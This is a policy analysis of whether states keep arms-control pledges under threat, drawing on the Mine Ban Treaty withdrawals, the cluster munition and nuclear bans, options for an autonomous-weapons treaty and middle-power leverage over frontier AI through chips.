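The threat increases the Emirates' dependence on the United States, since it now needs American help to protect the data centres as well as American permission to fill them with chips. But that help may also be more likely, because an attack on the campus would destroy property belonging to some of the largest American companies. The Emirates has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and worries about abandonment, so this could be a reason to want the data centres even if they give it little influence over AI.

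## Will a threatened state keep its pledge?

The United States can stop shipping chips to the Emirates if G42 breaks its commitments, but no supplier has similar leverage over how Finland or Estonia uses software its army already owns. If either country promises that an officer will approve every attack, other governments have to judge whether it would keep that promise during an invasion.

A promise is credible when others have reason to think its maker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A state with a stronger enemy might lose territory by keeping a promise of restraint, so the prospect of diplomatic embarrassment will not make its promise credible.

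### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make others believe them. They can sink costs by taking on an upfront expense they cannot recover, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty, usually imposed by voters, that they will suffer later if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

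A pledge of restraint can involve both sunk costs and tied hands. Suppose a government scraps 200 drones that can attack without human approval. The money lost on the drones is a sunk cost, which shows that the government was serious at the time but does not stop it from buying more. If it also passes a law requiring human approval, and would lose office for ignoring that law, it has tied its hands. The law restrains the government only if someone at home would find out about a breach.

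Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applied the same distinction to international bodies and agreements. Joining one may commit a government to a policy or merely signal its intentions. Signing the A Coruña declaration does little of either, because a state gives up nothing by signing and faces no penalty for ignoring it.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of signal. With instalment costs, a government commits itself to payments that continue whatever it does later. With reducible costs, it pays at the start but recovers some of the value if it follows through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a promise more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

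Jam-resistant radio links might be a reducible cost for an army that has promised human approval of attacks. They are expensive, and the army gets full value from them only if it keeps requiring officers to approve attacks. The links also make the promise easier to keep in battle. But the participants in Quek's experiments were not governments facing invasion, so the results are only suggestive.

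### Do treaties change what states do?

States keep most of their treaties. In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and other scholars concluded that punishment had little to do with this. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes outside a government's control, and recommended technical help and more openness instead of sanctions.

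Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has voted to cut music funding counts the mistakes at 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments, too, can choose treaties they will have no trouble keeping.

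Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate the problem with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. By this reasoning, perfect compliance with an AI declaration would be unimpressive if the signatories already did what it recommends, as Singapore did.

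The best-known statistical test of whether states keep their pledges looks at Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these countries were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than countries that had not accepted it.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. From then until they signed, they behaved much like countries that had already signed. Von Stein then adjusted for unmeasured influences on both signing and compliance, such as a government's belief in open markets. After this adjustment, signing made restrictions 13 percentage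 points less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect from the second year on.

On this view, the treaty mainly screens out governments that would not comply. The IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has removed most of its restrictions, and the effort of removing them deters those governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that expects to sign may start complying early to protect its reputation, so some of the improvement before signing may be an effect of the treaty. They also found that von Stein's model included a variable that almost perfectly identified who had signed, which made its estimates unreliable. When they changed one assumption at a time, allowing for selection lowered the estimated first-year effect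 only from about 14 points to 10.

Simmons and Hopkins then ran their own test. They took 66 countries that they could observe for four years before signing, the year of signing and the year after. For each one, they searched 1,634 six-year stretches of data for a similar country that had not signed. They found good matches, with the same history of restrictions and similar trade policies, for 42 to 47 of the 66. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

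That interval is wide, and matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences. Still, both sides found that signing had some effect, at least at first. It is less clear whether the result applies to weapons, because investors can usually see when a government restricts payments, and keeping currency rules does not expose a country to invasion. Von Stein concluded that signing constrains a state very little once the conditions behind its decision change, which is more worrying for a state whose neighbour has become more dangerous.

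### How much can others infer from a signature?

Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 100 states, 50 are sincere and always sign, while the other 50 would break the promise when it suited them. If the pledge demands so little that 80% of the insincere states sign too, 50 of the 90 signatories are sincere. A signatory then has a 56% chance of being sincere, only slightly above the 50% an outsider would have assumed before anyone signed.

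Now suppose the text requires signatories to admit inspectors or scrap some weapons, and only 20% of the insincere states sign. The list shrinks by a third, to 60 states, but it is much more informative because each signatory has an 83% chance of being sincere.

Demanding terms may also put off sincere states that are poor or vulnerable. If 20 of the 50 sincere states stay out, the remaining 30 sign alongside 10 insincere ones, and a signatory has a 75% chance of being sincere. A signature is still better evidence of sincerity than under the easy text, but the agreement loses 20 governments that would have kept the promise.

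An insincere government gave up little by signing at A Coruña because there were no inspections, so the shorter list of endorsers does not prove that the remaining ones are more sincere.

Even a test that requires a state to give something up shows only that the state intends to keep its promise under the conditions it expects. A government can pass it honestly and later change its mind when the danger grows.

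### How much danger a promise can survive

Suppose a state has promised not to use a certain weapon. Breaking the promise would cost it B = 10 in reputation and goodwill, while keeping it would add M = 100 to its losses if an enemy attacked. If p is the chance of attack, the state keeps the promise as long as

B > p × M.

With these invented figures, the state keeps its promise only while the chance of attack is below 10%. The expected loss from restraint is 5 when the chance is 5%, so the state keeps its promise, but the loss rises to 20 when the chance is 20%, and the state gives the promise up.

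Once an attack has begun, p is 1, and the state will keep its word only if it would lose more than 100 by breaking it. Few governments would value their reputation that highly while fighting for the country's survival. A pledge that is credible in peacetime can therefore lose its credibility in war.

Other countries' actions may also change the calculation. If an ally looks less reliable, an attack becomes more likely and would do the state more harm, so p and M both rise. If several neighbours abandon the same promise together, they share the criticism, so B falls. A fall in B from 10 to 6 would lower the threshold to 6%.

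When a treaty permits withdrawal, a state can leave with a smaller loss than it would suffer by breaking the treaty. If it loses only 4 by leaving lawfully, it will leave once the chance of attack passes 4%, even though it would not have broken the treaty until the chance reached 10%.

### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, has some of the most absolute terms in arms control. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off. They have four years to destroy their stocks and cannot attach reservations, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains. By the reasoning above, terms like these should have kept out most states that did not mean to comply, and Russia, China and the United States never joined.

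In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* notes that the joint decision came three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It also came soon after the United States suggested that it might put conditions on its promise to defend NATO allies. These governments had reason to think that an attack was more likely and that they might have less help if it came.

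A member can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), the three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five were at peace six months later, so all had left by 20 February 2026.

Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that the five gave similar reasons at the UN that autumn, citing their defence needs, the changing security environment and Russia's war against Ukraine. Poland said that as a NATO member it had to preserve a "credible defense posture". In *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, Stohl summarises the earlier argument from Poland and the Baltic states as wanting every available tool against Russian aggression.

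Finland promised not to lay mines in peacetime. It also said it would keep obeying the law of war and supporting mine clearance abroad, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*.

Lithuania had already left another treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) calls it unprecedented. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later, as mines do. That withdrawal may have made it easier to leave the mine ban treaty, since Lithuania's government had seen how other countries reacted.

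The treaty's rule for states at war may also have encouraged the five to leave. The rule prevents a government from leaving during a war, when it would most want to use mines. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to decide while it is still at peace, and may leave even if the invasion never happens.

The exits fit the break-even calculation, but it is easy to choose values of B, p and M that fit after the event. Of the six NATO members with a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the treaty. Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, so it might lose less by giving up mines. Norway also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty, so leaving might embarrass it more. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could have used them to predict confidently which of the six would stay.

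### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty because it was at war. On 21 July 2025 it announced that it would suspend its obligations until the war ended. Its foreign ministry says Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2014, and that their mass use since 2022 has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

The treaty has no provision for suspension, and its ban applies under any circumstances, which leaves little room to argue for one. The members affirmed at their December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, that the treaty does not allow suspension. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that they called on Ukraine to keep working with them.

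Ukraine may have used mines before it tried to suspend its treaty obligations. UN News (2025) describes signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls both the use and the attempted suspension grave breaches.

This is the closest real case to p = 1 in the calculation. Ukraine still tried to present its decision as lawful, which suggests that it expected open defiance to do it some harm. But it could expect little punishment from the United States, its most important arms supplier, because the Biden administration had announced in late 2024 that it would send Ukraine mines that the treaty bans.

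### What the critics say, and who stayed

Critics argue that mines are a poor way to defend a country. Human Rights Watch notes that civilians made up 85% of recorded landmine casualties in 2023, and children were 37% of the casualties whose age was known. It thinks the mines could do more harm to the five countries' own citizens than to an invader.

Human Rights Watch also suspects that the states withdrew more to show resolve than to gain a useful weapon. If so, leaving the treaty was itself a costly signal of the kind Fearon describes. A government that accepts international criticism to prepare for war may convince an enemy that it would fight, while making its other promises of restraint harder to believe.

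Bjertén and Varella object that humanitarian law is not "a smorgasbord" from which states can choose what to follow and when. The need for protection remains. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that landmines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The first of the five exits took effect only in the last days of that year, so this figure is not evidence of their effects.

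At least 22 other members, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the five states' withdrawals, and 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. The official response was milder. In the final report of their December meeting, the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this was not strong enough. A government considering another withdrawal from an arms treaty would probably conclude that leaving has few consequences.

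The treaty had 166 members before the exits and has 162 now, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*. Five left, so another state must have joined in the meantime. The treaty has kept 97% of its earlier members, but most of them face no likely invasion that mines would help to stop, so their staying is weak evidence of how a threatened state will behave.

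The five did not oppose the ban either. They abstained in autumn 2025 when the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted on its annual resolution supporting the treaty. The full Assembly then adopted the resolution by 159 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Russia cast the only vote against it, according to the UN record.

### Why software is different from mines

A country that has destroyed its landmines needs time to return to using them, because it must buy or make new ones, train soldiers and lay the mines. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start production. Finland was to begin training conscripts with mines gradually from 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*. Other governments can see much of this preparation.

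An army can remove human approval from a weapon much faster. Suppose a drone finds a tank, sends a picture to an officer and waits for permission to attack. A software update could make it attack unless the officer objects within two seconds, or attack without asking at all, and nothing visible from outside would change.

A breach that nobody discovers doesn't damage a state's reputation. If only one breach in five were discovered, the penalty of 10 in the earlier example would have an expected value of 2. The state would then keep its promise only while the chance of attack was below 2%.

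The speed of the change also makes the promise easier to keep in peacetime. Finland had to leave the mine treaty well before any war, or it would have had no mines when it needed them. An army that can drop human approval in an afternoon loses much less by waiting until war to do so. That speed should also make its peacetime restraint less reassuring to an enemy, which will plan for the drones it expects to meet in the first week of fighting.

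An army that has never flown its drones without approval does not know how often they would hit a bus or one of its own vehicles. To prepare properly for the change, it would still have to test the drones in that mode and train people to use them, which would leave some evidence, though less than a mine factory does.

The lesson about changing circumstances applies more directly. Finland and Estonia expect autonomous systems to help make up for their small numbers, so giving them up could hurt at least as much as giving up mines did. If they joined an absolute ban and the danger from Russia grew, they would have the same reasons to leave, and they have learned from the mine treaty that they could leave together with few consequences.

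### Promises that would be easier to keep

In the break-even calculation, a state keeps its promise until the chance of attack reaches B divided by M, where B is what the state loses by breaching the treaty and M is what it loses through restraint. Raising B or reducing M therefore makes a treaty more durable.

**Reciprocal obligations** reduce the loss, because a state has to hold back only towards enemies that do the same. Many countries attached such a condition to the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons, keeping the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. The mine treaty does not allow conditions of this kind.

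Reciprocity would work less well for autonomous weapons. If Russia stayed out of the treaty, a Finnish promise conditional on reciprocity would not restrain Finland in the one war it is preparing for. If both countries joined, neither could easily see whether the other had removed human approval, so each could accuse the other of doing it first. Downs and colleagues add that a punishment deters only if the violator loses at least as much as it gained by cheating. Estonia could not impose such a loss on Russia by loosening the rules on its own drones. There is also the moral objection that civilians on one side would lose protection because of what the other side's army did.

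Notice periods give other members time to object and neighbours time to prepare. Six months is a meaningful delay for a weapon that a country has to manufacture and lay. But a state could change its software in secret on the day it gave notice, or without giving notice at all.

A longer notice period could even backfire by giving a cautious government more reason to leave before it sees any sign of danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government waits for signs of danger before giving notice, and that the chance of attack is 10% a year once those signs appear. The chance of an attack before the government is free to act is about 5% with six months' notice and 19% with two years' notice.

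A treaty could also let a state at war suspend the rule openly, if it reports what it does and resumes its obligations afterwards. Ukraine might have accepted that. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines warns that states would then pause their humanitarian duties "precisely when they are needed most". If armies use a weapon only in war, a rule they can suspend in war would achieve almost nothing. Suspension makes more sense for peacetime duties such as limits on stockpiles.

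**Published weapons reviews** could make breaking a pledge more politically damaging, especially in a country with a free press. States that follow the law of war already have to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. If Finland published a summary of each review, saying who approves an attack and what the weapon does when it loses contact, its parliament and allies could compare that with what the army later did. The government would have to keep some details secret, such as how a drone responds to jamming. It would also need to promise a new review whenever an update changed people's role in using the weapon, because the published summary would otherwise soon be out of date.

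Outside inspection is more promising for frontier AI than for weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would need little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have improved them.

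None of the technical methods would catch a change to a drone, whose software may run on a single small processor. Methods that rely on people apply better to drones. Somebody has to write the update, and the drone's operators will notice that it no longer requires permission. Israeli officers described Lavender to journalists even though no international programme protected them. But Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and soldiers defending their country from invasion may be very loyal. Armies could also keep sealed records of each approval for outsiders to examine after a war. The records would not stop a breach at the time, but commanders might be more careful if they expected someone to read them.

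Narrower promises may help most because they reduce what a state gives up. Suppose Finland promised only that its drones would never attack in a town without human approval, and that this raised its losses in a war by 20, instead of 100 under a broader promise. If the penalty for breaking the promise were 10, Finland would keep it until the chance of attack reached 50%. Finland's actual proposal on drones that lose their radio link follows the same logic.

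A narrow promise, which Downs and colleagues would call shallow, can protect more people than a broad one if states are more likely to keep it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a broad rule would spare 100 civilians in a war if kept and has a 10% chance of lasting past the first week, while a narrow rule would spare 40 and has an 80% chance. The broad rule would spare 10 civilians on average and the narrow rule 32.

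A pledge can also exclude the situation in which it would matter. Finland gives up almost nothing by pledging not to lay mines in peacetime, because it wants the mines for wartime, when the pledge does not apply.

The mine withdrawals offer some evidence that threatened states may be more likely to keep modest rules than bans. A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts how armies use mines without banning them. Campaigners in the 1990s found it so weak that they pushed for a ban instead, which became the Ottawa treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Ottawa treaty but are still parties to the protocol.

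## Have treaties made without the great powers changed what those powers do?

Campaigners argue that a weapons ban can restrain even countries that refuse to sign it. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) uses this argument to urge states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the great powers. It claims that such a treaty would stigmatise the worst of these weapons, so that making or using them would damage the reputation even of non-members. It cites as precedents the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three, and Finland and its neighbours have left the landmine treaty.

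### Landmines

The United States best fits the claim that treaties made without the great powers change what those powers do. Its forces scattered more than 100,000 mines of all types in the 1991 Gulf War, then used almost no anti-personnel mines for the next three decades. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and producing them in 1997.

But the American export ban came five years before the treaty. American commanders also disliked mines because they could slow or injure their own troops. The campaign for a ban was already influencing Congress in the early 1990s, so public pressure may have changed American policy without the treaty adding much. When Presidents Obama and Biden promised not to use mines, both made an exception for the Korean peninsula, where American planners thought mines were most useful.

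The restraint was easy to reverse. Biden sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and the Trump administration lifted the ban on American use in 2025. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, points out that the shipment went against Biden's own 2022 policy, and it now counts the United States again among the countries that develop, produce or acquire mines.

Russia laid mines in Chechnya in the 1990s and has used them extensively in Ukraine, so the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has had no visible effect on its conduct in war. China limited its mine exports in 1996, before the treaty. Its army has not fought a major war since, so nobody knows whether it would use mines in one.

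More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, lists 12 countries outside the treaty banning them that still develop, produce or acquire them, including China, Russia and Singapore. FCNL describes only four countries as actively producing or developing mines: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. Most of the countries that stopped joined the treaty, so their stopping is not evidence that it affects non-members. Myanmar has not joined, and in 2025 it had the most casualties of any country for the third year running, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The treaty still attracts some states with dangerous neighbours, such as Lebanon, which joined recently although Israel remains outside.

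Trade in anti-personnel mines changed more than their use did. Open sales between governments almost disappeared in the mid-1990s and stayed rare for about three decades. A government loses only income by refusing to sell mines, but its army may lose territory if it refuses to lay them.

### Cluster munitions

In 2006, a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, and on its last day Norway announced separate talks on one. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin. By 2022, its members had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. Human Rights Watch knew of no member that had used the weapons since 2008, and said that many of the 47 non-members with stocks were phasing them out.

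American policy seemed to be moving the same way. US forces had used cluster munitions heavily in Iraq in 2003. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon decided that from the end of 2018 it would use only types that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. Over the next decade, outside investigators confirmed only one American use, a strike in Yemen in 2009. Because these changes followed the conference, they are better evidence of a treaty's influence than the American record on mines.

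In 2017 the Pentagon dropped its deadline to stop using cluster munitions with high dud rates, saying it lacked adequate replacements. In July 2023 President Biden began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, waiving Congress's ban on exporting cluster munitions with dud rates above 1%. Britain, Canada and Spain, which belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, publicly distanced themselves from the decision, but the shipments continued. The United States could send the shells only because it had kept old stocks that the treaty would have required it to destroy.

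Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine since the first days of the 2022 invasion. Ukraine has used them too, and neither country has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear ban is the weakest of the three precedents. In 2016, 123 states voted in the General Assembly to begin negotiations, and negotiators adopted the treaty the following year. The Netherlands cast the only vote against it, and Singapore was the only state to abstain. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined since. China had roughly 270 warheads in 2017 and about 600 by 2025, and Britain raised the ceiling on its arsenal in 2021.

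The United States took the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons seriously enough to oppose it. In 2016 it urged NATO allies to vote against the negotiations, and in 2020 it urged members of the treaty to withdraw. It presumably feared that allies would come under pressure to stop hosting American nuclear weapons or planning for their use. No NATO member has joined, so that fear has not yet been tested.

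### Banks, bases and manuals

A treaty's stigma can affect a non-member through its companies, its allies or its own armed forces. Companies have responded most clearly. In 2002 Norway's state oil fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering because it made landmines. In 2015 the company said it had stopped making both mines and cluster munitions, although Singapore belongs to neither treaty. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Both companies had many other products to sell. Investors have much less influence over state arsenals in Russia or Myanmar, or over the makers of nuclear missiles, which have guaranteed government customers.

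Allies that joined such treaties have changed great powers' behavior a little. The United States removed cluster munitions from bases in Norway and Britain after those countries joined the treaty banning them. But the treaty lets its members fight alongside a non-member that uses the weapons, a provision that several NATO countries wanted. In 2024 German journalists reported that some of the cluster shells for Ukraine had come from an American depot in Germany, which is a member of the treaty.

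The evidence of change is weakest for military manuals. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war treats these bans as binding only on the states that joined them. Otherwise it describes American policy, which a defence secretary can change with a memo. Memos changed the policy on cluster munitions in 2017 and on mines in 2025.

Governments do try to limit the embarrassment. Supporters of sending American mines to Ukraine stressed that the mines would destroy themselves after a set time, though FCNL notes that these mechanisms often fail. Officials would not bother with such arguments if stigma didn't matter to them. In the earlier calculation about threatened states, stigma raises B, the penalty for using the weapon, but apparently not by much. Non-members have avoided the weapon when they had little need of it, but stopped doing so when they or a partner needed it in a major war.

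### Seismometers and the six-nation offer

Small states have also tried to influence the great powers by supplying technical help. During the Cold War, one objection to a complete ban on nuclear tests was that a country might hide an explosion underground. Instruments in other countries can record the waves that an underground explosion sends through the earth, so states without nuclear weapons could help detect one.

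Norway ran one of the world's largest seismometer arrays, which it had built with the United States. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up an expert group on seismic monitoring. In the expert group's first large trial, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged data from 75 stations.

In 1986, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania met in Mexico and appealed to the nuclear powers to stop testing. They offered to help verify a halt by sending instruments and experts to the American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet Union, which had suspended its own tests a year earlier, welcomed the offer. The Reagan administration declined it. The offer addressed the concern about cheating, but the administration's main objection was that the United States had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

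The technical work proved useful ten years later. By then the Cold War was over and the nuclear powers wanted a treaty. The 1996 test ban drew on the expert group's methods for its monitoring network, which includes stations in Finland and Norway. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped test explosions by the time they signed it. (The treaty is still not in force, because it needs ratification by several states that have not given it, including the United States and China.)

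Smaller states could do similar work on autonomous weapons, for example by developing tamper-resistant records of who approved an attack. Such tools might shorten negotiations once the great powers wanted limits, but the 1986 offer suggests they would not make the great powers want them. Monitoring would also be harder than it was for nuclear tests. Norway could record a Soviet explosion from its own territory, but it cannot detect a software change in a Russian drone.

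### Where could a treaty on autonomous weapons go next?

The CCW's expert group has until the end of 2028 to produce "an instrument" by consensus. Supporters of a treaty can work within that mandate or try another route. The table includes a little-used procedure in Article 8 of the CCW.

| Route | How negotiations start | How states adopt a text | Position of the great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
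| CCW expert group | Mandate already agreed for 2027–28 | Consensus | Present, each able to block |
| CCW conference under Article 8 | At least 65 of the 128 parties agree | Probably consensus | Invited; could probably block the result |
| General Assembly conference | Majority vote in the Assembly | Usually a two-thirds vote | Invited, without a veto |
| Separate process | A host invites willing states | Rules the participants choose; two-thirds in both earlier cases | Full part only if they accept the aim |

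The best argument for staying in the CCW is that it already includes the countries whose weapons matter most. The United States, Russia and China have all joined its ban on blinding lasers, which took effect before armies used such lasers widely (ICRC, 2026). That is a better record with the great powers than any of the three bans made without them, although blinding lasers were never as important to armies as autonomous drones are becoming. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that treating anything short of a ban as failure may hide how much states already agree on.

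The argument against staying in the CCW talks is that Russia and the United States have already used the consensus rule to weaken the mandate and could do the same to the text. Small states have the same right to object, but Human Rights Watch argues that they use it less freely because they fear alienating allies. It adds that they need not choose between the CCW and another forum, since work elsewhere would not stop the CCW talks.

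Article 8 probably offers a way to start negotiations over one state's objection. Stop Killer Robots explains that one or more states can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If at least 65 agree, the UN must call a conference open to every state. There may be enough support, since in August the campaign counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft. But many of them might hesitate to overrule Russia and the United States, and the conference would probably still have to adopt the protocol by consensus, so one objector might still block it.

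Vestner and Cleobury (2026) note in *AI in the Military Domain* that the General Assembly would give every country a vote, whereas only the parties can vote in the CCW. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* also favours the Assembly, because talks there could go beyond the CCW's focus on the law of war and human control. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that states may be missing a chance to align their work on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI, and the Assembly already deals with both.

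A vote to negotiate a treaty would be harder to win than the resolutions so far, since only about 100 states backed binding rules in Geneva. The nuclear talks began after 123 states voted for them, and they produced a treaty within a year without any nuclear-armed state taking part.

Supporters could also wait for the CCW text and take it to the Assembly if a state blocks it in 2028. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did this in 2013, as did supporters of the nuclear test ban in 1996 after India objected. Both groups already had a finished treaty text. If negotiators keep weakening the CCW text to satisfy Russia and the United States, there may be little in it worth taking to the Assembly.

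A separate process would probably be fastest. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony. To take full part in the final talks, a government had to endorse a declaration committing it to negotiate a ban. That kept out states that wanted to obstruct, but not everyone with something to lose. More than half the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions joined the talks on banning them, as did two-thirds of the producers and users, according to Human Rights Watch.

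Estonia, which objects to a treaty, would probably stay away from such a process. Finland would have a harder choice, because it called for negotiations in 2025 but wants the main makers and users of these weapons to join. Singapore has preferred the CCW.

Seven states are the obvious group to organise a treaty on AI weapons without the great powers. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027 within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Austria, Ireland and Mexico helped lead all three earlier bans, and each of the others except Panama helped lead one.

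No government in Geneva seems to have offered to start separate talks, as Norway did in 2006. Reactions in the days after the conference came mainly from organisations. The Red Cross renewed its call for binding rules, Jurist reports, and Løvold concluded that states serious about the issue would have to act elsewhere. Campaigners were already calling for a separate process after the CCW talks failed in 2021, according to Amnesty International UK, but five years later the talks are still in the CCW. Governments may want to see how the expert group does in 2027 before one of them takes on the work and expense of hosting separate talks.

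### Would stigma work on software?

A landmine has no civilian use, but the cameras, chips and image-recognition software in an autonomous drone have many. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could exclude a company for making mines, and it could avoid firms that sell finished autonomous weapons, but it could not sensibly exclude every company whose chips might end up in a weapon.

AI software is also easy to copy. The mine trade shrank partly because governments could stop shipments of a physical product, but an army or armed group that already has targeting software can install it on another thousand drones without asking the supplier. Refusing to export finished weapons would still slow buyers who cannot assemble their own, but probably not for long.

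The hardest problem for both stigma and verification is that outsiders cannot easily see a breach. A deminer who finds a mine can show it as evidence and often name the country that made it, but a government accused of letting a drone choose its target can say that an officer approved the strike.

The great powers also want autonomous weapons more than the United States wanted landmines after 1991. Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises American dominance in autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. States that stay outside a treaty have usually given up weapons they could do without, so this demand makes a ban that relies on shame less likely to work.

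Stigma might work better against a narrower target. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which many people find more disturbing than drones that attack tanks. A manufacturer would have trouble advertising such a weapon without attracting attention, and investors could identify the product. But an army could still secretly give its own weapons the ability to target people.

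## Can middle powers together make the leading AI states accept limits?

Rules on autonomous weapons have to cover software that thousands of workshops could copy. Frontier AI depends on far fewer factories, machines and sites, and several of the most important are in middle powers. If those countries acted together, they could probably slow American AI development and make it more expensive. Getting both the United States and China to accept limits would be much harder, because many of these countries rely on American protection and have already used much of their best leverage, control of chipmaking equipment, against China.

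### What middle powers control

| Lever | Main holders | How soon it would bite | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment, materials and chips | Netherlands, Japan, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks or months for chips and chemicals; a year or more for new machines | Loss of American parts, design software or military support; Chinese limits on rare earths |
| Market access and regulation | European Union, Japan, Britain, India | Months where a law exists, years where it does not | Tariffs; pressure not to enforce; withdrawal of models |
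| Data centre sites and energy | Gulf states, Nordic countries, Canada | Days for sites in use, years for planned ones | Refusal to supply chips; projects moved elsewhere |
| Research talent | Britain, Canada, France, India | Years | Higher pay and easier visas |
| Refusal to buy | Every government, and companies that follow it | Months, as contracts end | Loss of access to models and cloud services |

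The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The mirrors in those machines come from Germany, and Japanese companies supply a large share of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use. Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that goes with them. If these governments refused export licences, developers would soon stop receiving new chips. A ban on machine sales alone would work slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they have. Neither measure would switch off the chips already in American data centres.

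The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so a new embargo by a coalition of middle powers would take much more from the United States than from China. American officials would accuse the coalition of helping China win the AI race. They could also block the supply of American parts for ASML's machines, and Taiwan and South Korea would have to consider whether the United States might stop helping to defend them.

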